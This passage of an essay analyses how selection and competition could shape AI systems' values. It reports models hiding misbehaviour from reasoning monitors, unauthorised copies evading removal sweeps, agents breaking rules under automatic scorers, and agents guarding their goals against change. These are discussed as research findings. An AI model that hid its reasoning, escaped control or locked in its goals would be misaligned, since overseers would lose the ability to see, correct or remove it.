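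At present people pay for the copies. In examples from Brennan and colleagues, a developer keeps the versions that score well in training, a customer gives the next job to the agent that finished the last one, and a platform cuts off an agent that breaks its rules. AI systems thus multiply when somebody finds them worth their running cost. Hanson's argument allows for this, since it also covers worlds where a government decides who may reproduce. But a model can win customers without wanting to have copies, just as wheat has spread over much of the Earth without wanting anything.

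### Domesticated or feral

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition would favour selfish AI systems. One of his reasons, as Ao and Wu summarise it, is that an AI with few moral constraints can behave responsibly when that is useful and still take profitable actions that a constrained one rules out. For instance, a sales agent that never lies may sell less than one that tells the truth only when customers can check.

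The philosopher Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think this argument assumes the wrong kind of evolution. In *The Selfish Machine*, they question how much natural selection can tell us about advanced AI, and Boudry's later work compares AI development to the domestication of animals. An article at Human Progress explains that animals are domesticated when humans control their reproduction. Breeders do not let aggressive dogs have puppies, so most dogs are friendly to people. House cats mostly choose their own mates and are only partly domesticated. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry concludes that even a fierce race between AI companies is unlikely to make their products selfish or hungry for power.

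The analogy with dog breeding seems right that people do most of the selecting today. It is less reassuring about the result, because breeders get the traits they want, and some want aggression. A company that barely breaks even may need the AI agent that bargains hardest, so economic pressure on the company could also shape which agents it selects.

Breeders also select only on what they can see, but a dog would find it hard to hide its temper for years. In an experiment that Brennan and colleagues cite, however, researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour that showed up in their written reasoning. When the pressure was strong enough, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

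Müller and colleagues distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts that this matches his own distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Both sides think feral AI would be dangerous. They disagree mainly about how close it is, and Boudry calls the other side's assessment overstated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer with the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone makes it measurable.

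#### How good control has to be

A press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says human control over the reproduction of AI must be "absolute and complete". TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* explains that any imperfect control selects for whatever helps a system escape it.

This seems slightly too strict. Suppose, for illustration, that each unauthorised copy turns into twenty between one sweep by the authorities and the next. If a sweep removes 99% of them, each copy leaves 0.2 survivors on average and the line dies out. If a variant hides so well that sweeps remove only 90%, each copy leaves two, and the line doubles from one sweep to the next. Any removal rate above 95% is enough to make a line die out, but the authorities have to achieve it against every variant that appears.

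Weak control also gives such variants more chances to appear. If each copy leaves an average of 0.2 surviving copies, the line produces an average of 1.25 surviving copies before it dies out, counting the first. At 0.9 survivors per copy, that average rises to ten. Chassang draws a similar lesson from medicine, where antibiotic doses too weak to stop ordinary bacteria still select for resistant ones.

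### When resources buy more copies

In Chassang's own model, people no longer choose which agents multiply. AI agents run farms that grow either barley or hops, and each has to trade with a farm of the other kind to make beer. An agent then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in winning new farms. The number of farms is fixed, so generosity towards humans leaves an agent with fewer successors, much as repairing the church roof does for a household at subsistence.

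Each agent followed a "constitution", a list of up to ten short principles that its trading partner could read. Chassang simulated 100 farms for 100 rounds and ran the simulation ten times for each starting constitution. An OpenAI language model made every decision. In each round, 40 farms changed hands. Agents that had invested more were more likely to win them, and each farm they won took on the winner's constitution. After each round, the agents revised their constitutions, and each constitution also had a 25% chance of having one principle rewritten from scratch.

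All the constitutions began by telling agents to give at least half their beer to humans, but they differed in their other rules:

- **Altruists** traded with anyone.
- **Enforcers** refused partners who did not promise humans at least 40%.
- **Norm enforcers** also refused partners who were not selective in the same way.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcers** gave humans only 30% when their partner had made no promise to share, and relaxed their trading rules when the average share going to humans fell below 40%.

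| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Units of beer given to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

These results cover whole runs, during which generosity declined under every constitution. Under the first three, it had fallen to about 6% of the beer by the last twenty rounds. Norm enforcers gave away a larger share than enforcers did, but hardly more beer in total, because they refused so many trades that they produced less.

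Chassang's mathematical version explains why simple enforcement fails. When every agent shares, one that stops checking its partners loses nothing, so checking can disappear. Agents that stop sharing can then multiply unpunished. Norm enforcers close this gap by refusing anyone who drops any part of the rule, but they are vulnerable once enough selfish agents have appeared. If *u* is the selfish fraction of the population and enforcers give away a share *s* of their output, the expected amounts left for expansion are

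selfish agent: *u*

norm enforcer: (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*).

If *s* is one half, selfish agents outcompete enforcers once they make up more than a third of the population. Repeated mutations will eventually take them past that point, and it is much harder for enforcers to recover. In a population of ten, where mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, enforcers would make up the whole population only about 0.2% of the time.

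In this version, pragmatic norm enforcers avoid the trap by giving humans nothing until the enforcers are a large majority of the population. When *s* is one half, they need to wait until they are at least two-thirds of it. If they do, and if mutations are rare and selfish agents are the only alternative, they make up the whole population at least half of the time in the long run.

The simulation does not cleanly separate selection from learning. Agents rewrote their constitutions after seeing their recent results, and were told to add useful facts about seeds. This rewriting alone could have crowded out promises to humans, even if every farm had expanded equally. Chassang also assumes that agents can read each other's principles and that production stays spread among many of them. The second assumption matters because an agent that brewed alone would have no partners to punish it.

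The humans in this model give nothing back. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adds people who do, and finds that the outcome depends on which systems they reward. If people who receive help become richer and buy more computers for AI systems of every kind, only the helpful systems give anything up, like the families who build Hanson's bridges. If people give the extra computers only to the systems that helped them, helpfulness can spread. Selection may then favour systems that divide their effort between helping humans and serving themselves.

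### How long good conduct lasts

Brennan and colleagues examine this second case, in which people decide which behaviour earns copies. All the copies in a lineage face the same choice between completing a task and obeying a rule. The environment then rewards one of these actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that chose it leaves *m* copies, and the others leave none. If a fraction *f* of the copies do the task, and the environment rewards the task with probability *p*, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

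log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

A lineage grows fastest when *f* = *p*. If people reward the task 80% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies do the task and 20% obey the rule. A single copy would succeed more often by always doing the task, but a lineage of such copies disappears the first time people reward obeying the rule. The same logic applies to the squirrels that store nuts for winters of unknown length. If people never reward the task in some situation, the best *f* for that situation is zero, so breeders can in principle select for copies that always obey the rule in it.

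They need severe penalties to do this when the task is sometimes worth doing. In the 80% example, if copies that wrongly do the task keep a tenth of the successors they would otherwise have had, the best *f* rises to 89%. If they keep a fifth or more, the fastest-growing lineage ignores the rule completely. It also ignores the rule if each copy has its own independent judge, because one bad verdict can no longer destroy the whole lineage.

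An agent can also gradually lose what people have taught it. Brennan and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to obey a rule in a human environment, then moves to a "sandbox", a test environment where an automatic scorer rewards only finished tasks. The agent keeps a running count of what has earned rewards, and it breaks the rule more often as the count shifts.

| Times people rewarded the rule | Sandbox trials before half of all copies break it | Trials before a first violation is more likely than not |
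|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The last column assumes that an evaluator checks one copy per trial. If the evaluator checks a hundred, the figure in the bottom row falls from 37 to about four. An agent that gives more weight to recent experience turns against the rule even sooner. If it moves a tenth of the way towards each new result, seven sandbox trials are enough to turn half its copies against the rule, however long its earlier training lasted.

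Small neural networks showed the same pattern. After 21 sandbox trials per situation, a network that kept retraining on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time. Similar networks that learned only from the newest result broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four trials. Brennan and colleagues stress that nobody has tested this on language models yet, and they have proposed an experiment. Their model also excludes agents that manipulate their evaluators.

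These results don't depend on the agents being poor. Scarcity could still matter through its effect on developers. An automatic scorer is probably cheaper than human judges, so a company short of money has more reason to rely on one.

### Selection on the people who use AI

AI could also change which human values spread. In Ao and Wu's model, pairs of strangers play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same points as in the tit-for-tat example. Selfish people always cheat. For conditional cooperators, mutual cooperation is worth 3 extra points, so they cooperate if they think the other person is likely enough to. Nobody can see which type a stranger is.

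Everyone can act through a "moral AI", which cannot cheat, or through an unconstrained one, and strangers can see which one the other has chosen. Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Without AI, there are too few of them for a cooperator to trust a stranger, so everyone cheats and gets 1 point. With AI, 70% of the cooperators choose the moral AI. The other cooperators can then safely cooperate with them, but selfish people can also safely cheat them. Cooperators average 1.31 points and selfish people 2.12.

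Everyone is better off than before, but selfish people gain most. If people with more points leave more successors, the share of conditional cooperators falls from 40% towards about 17%, and at that level nobody wants a moral AI any longer. Without the technology, the share would have stayed at 40%.

If the moral AI leaves its user free to cheat 10% of the time, the share of cooperators falls a little further, to about 15.5%. If strangers can see which AI someone uses only 80% of the time, the fall stops earlier, at about 21%. Letting people refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI could prevent the fall altogether. One possible outcome is then that everybody uses the moral AI and cooperators and selfish people do equally well, though other outcomes still favour the selfish.

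Ao and Wu offer no data, and their model doesn't predict how fast any of this would happen. They also assume that material success brings more successors, or at least more imitators. In rich countries, where extra income no longer seems to bring more children, the effect would have to work mainly through imitation. The effect could be much stronger at subsistence.

### Agents that guard their goals

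AI successors might escape selection on their values by preventing their goals from changing. An agent that wants old churches restored has good reason to keep wanting it, because a future version of itself that stopped caring would restore fewer of them. Human parents can only hope that their children will share such a wish, but an AI could copy its goals exactly, compare each copy with the original and delete any that differed. That would end random drift, and learning would change only the AI's methods. The result might be value lock-in, where one set of values lasts indefinitely because nothing that remains can change it.

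Exact copying does not stop selection between lineages, however. Brennan and colleagues show this with a population of lineages that never learn. Suppose the lineages are spread evenly from never doing a task to always doing it, so that the average copy does it half the time. If the environment then rewards the task ten times in a row, the average rises to 92%, although no lineage has changed its habits. A single mind that counted the same ten rewards would have shifted just as far. Exact copying even makes selection more efficient, because copies, unlike human children, always inherit their parent's values.

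Selection continues until one lineage is left, or the survivors make a binding agreement or move out of each other's reach. The goals that had prevailed by then would be locked in, and they might not be the ones the founders cared about. People who want their own values to last might therefore try to end the competition early, but that would also lock in any mistakes of theirs.

Changing conditions make it harder for even a lineage without rivals to preserve its values. An agent that always wants to restore churches has to decide whether a simulated church counts, and two copies that start out identical may decide differently after different experiences. The agent could avoid learning anything that might affect its answer, but that has drawbacks. In Brennan and colleagues' comparison, an agent that gives all its past experience equal weight resists the sandbox best but is slow to adapt when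 people's judgments change, and selection can favour an agent that gives older experience less weight in a changing world. Guarding its values should therefore do an agent the least harm in the slowly changing future that Hanson expects, and the most in the upheavals before it.

Alternatively, goals may hardly affect behaviour while competition lasts. An agent that wants churches restored in a million years and an agent that wants as many copies as possible may do exactly the same things now, because both need to save, expand and defend themselves. If they leave equally many successors, selection favours neither, and what looks like a loss of values is only a constraint on acting on them. Chassang's pragmatic norm enforcers behave like this in the mathematical version of the model. While they are a minority, they act just like selfish agents and so do no worse, but they keep their commitment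 and start sharing when it is safe. In the market models, too, traders survived by being patient and well informed, whatever they liked to buy.

But an agent that cares about people alive today has to spend resources on them now, because it cannot make up for their deaths by being generous in a million years. Competition among patient agents that guard their goals would therefore put the least pressure on aims with no deadline and the most on concern for people who need help now.

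An agent that can postpone pursuing an aim still has to remember it until then. In Chassang's simulation, a constitution could hold only ten principles, and growth objectives and facts about seeds slowly replaced promises to humans. An agent with a better memory might avoid this, but for as long as the competition lasted, it would have to keep protecting an aim that did not help it.

### What carries over from the human argument

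Most of the argument would also apply to emulations, because they would start as human minds, with human drives and a wide range of human ideals. If cheap copying kept them poor, any money they spent on old churches would leave less for running copies. Selection among them would also be faster and more exact than among people.

However, Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that evolution could favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Suppose a job needs a hundred workers today and ten tomorrow, and each costs $2 an hour to run. A group whose spare members agree to be deleted pays $20 an hour tomorrow, while a group whose members insist on living pays $200. The mothers in Rogers's model give half weight to a daughter's survival, but an exact copy carries everything its original does,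 so selection could lead an emulation to value its copy's survival as highly as its own. A loyal group could still have almost any collective aim, including restoring churches.

The selection part of the argument applies better than the poverty part to AI systems that people train and pay for. These systems vary, copies resemble their originals, and some are copied far more than others. But they can start with whatever aims training gives them, and they are copied more when developers and customers approve of them. That could favor honesty or skill at seeming honest, depending on what developers and customers can check.

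Hanson predicts an abstract wish for descendants. This prediction fits AI systems best if they come to control their own copying and understand causes well enough to pursue that wish effectively. While humans control the copying, a system that does its job well may spread just as fast as one that wants descendants.

Wealth protects human ideals only if extra income eventually stops leading people to have more children. That protection does not extend to AI successors, because someone who profits from every additional copy of a worker has no reason to stop making copies until the profit disappears.

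Copies would also lack the fresh start that let Europeans change their priorities so quickly after the war. Children who grew up in security did not have to unlearn their parents' fear of hunger. A copy of an adult emulation that had learned to put survival first would start with that priority, and a trained AI would start with whatever priorities its last round of training had left. Prosperity might not change either of them much unless somebody retrained them or started copying a different mind.
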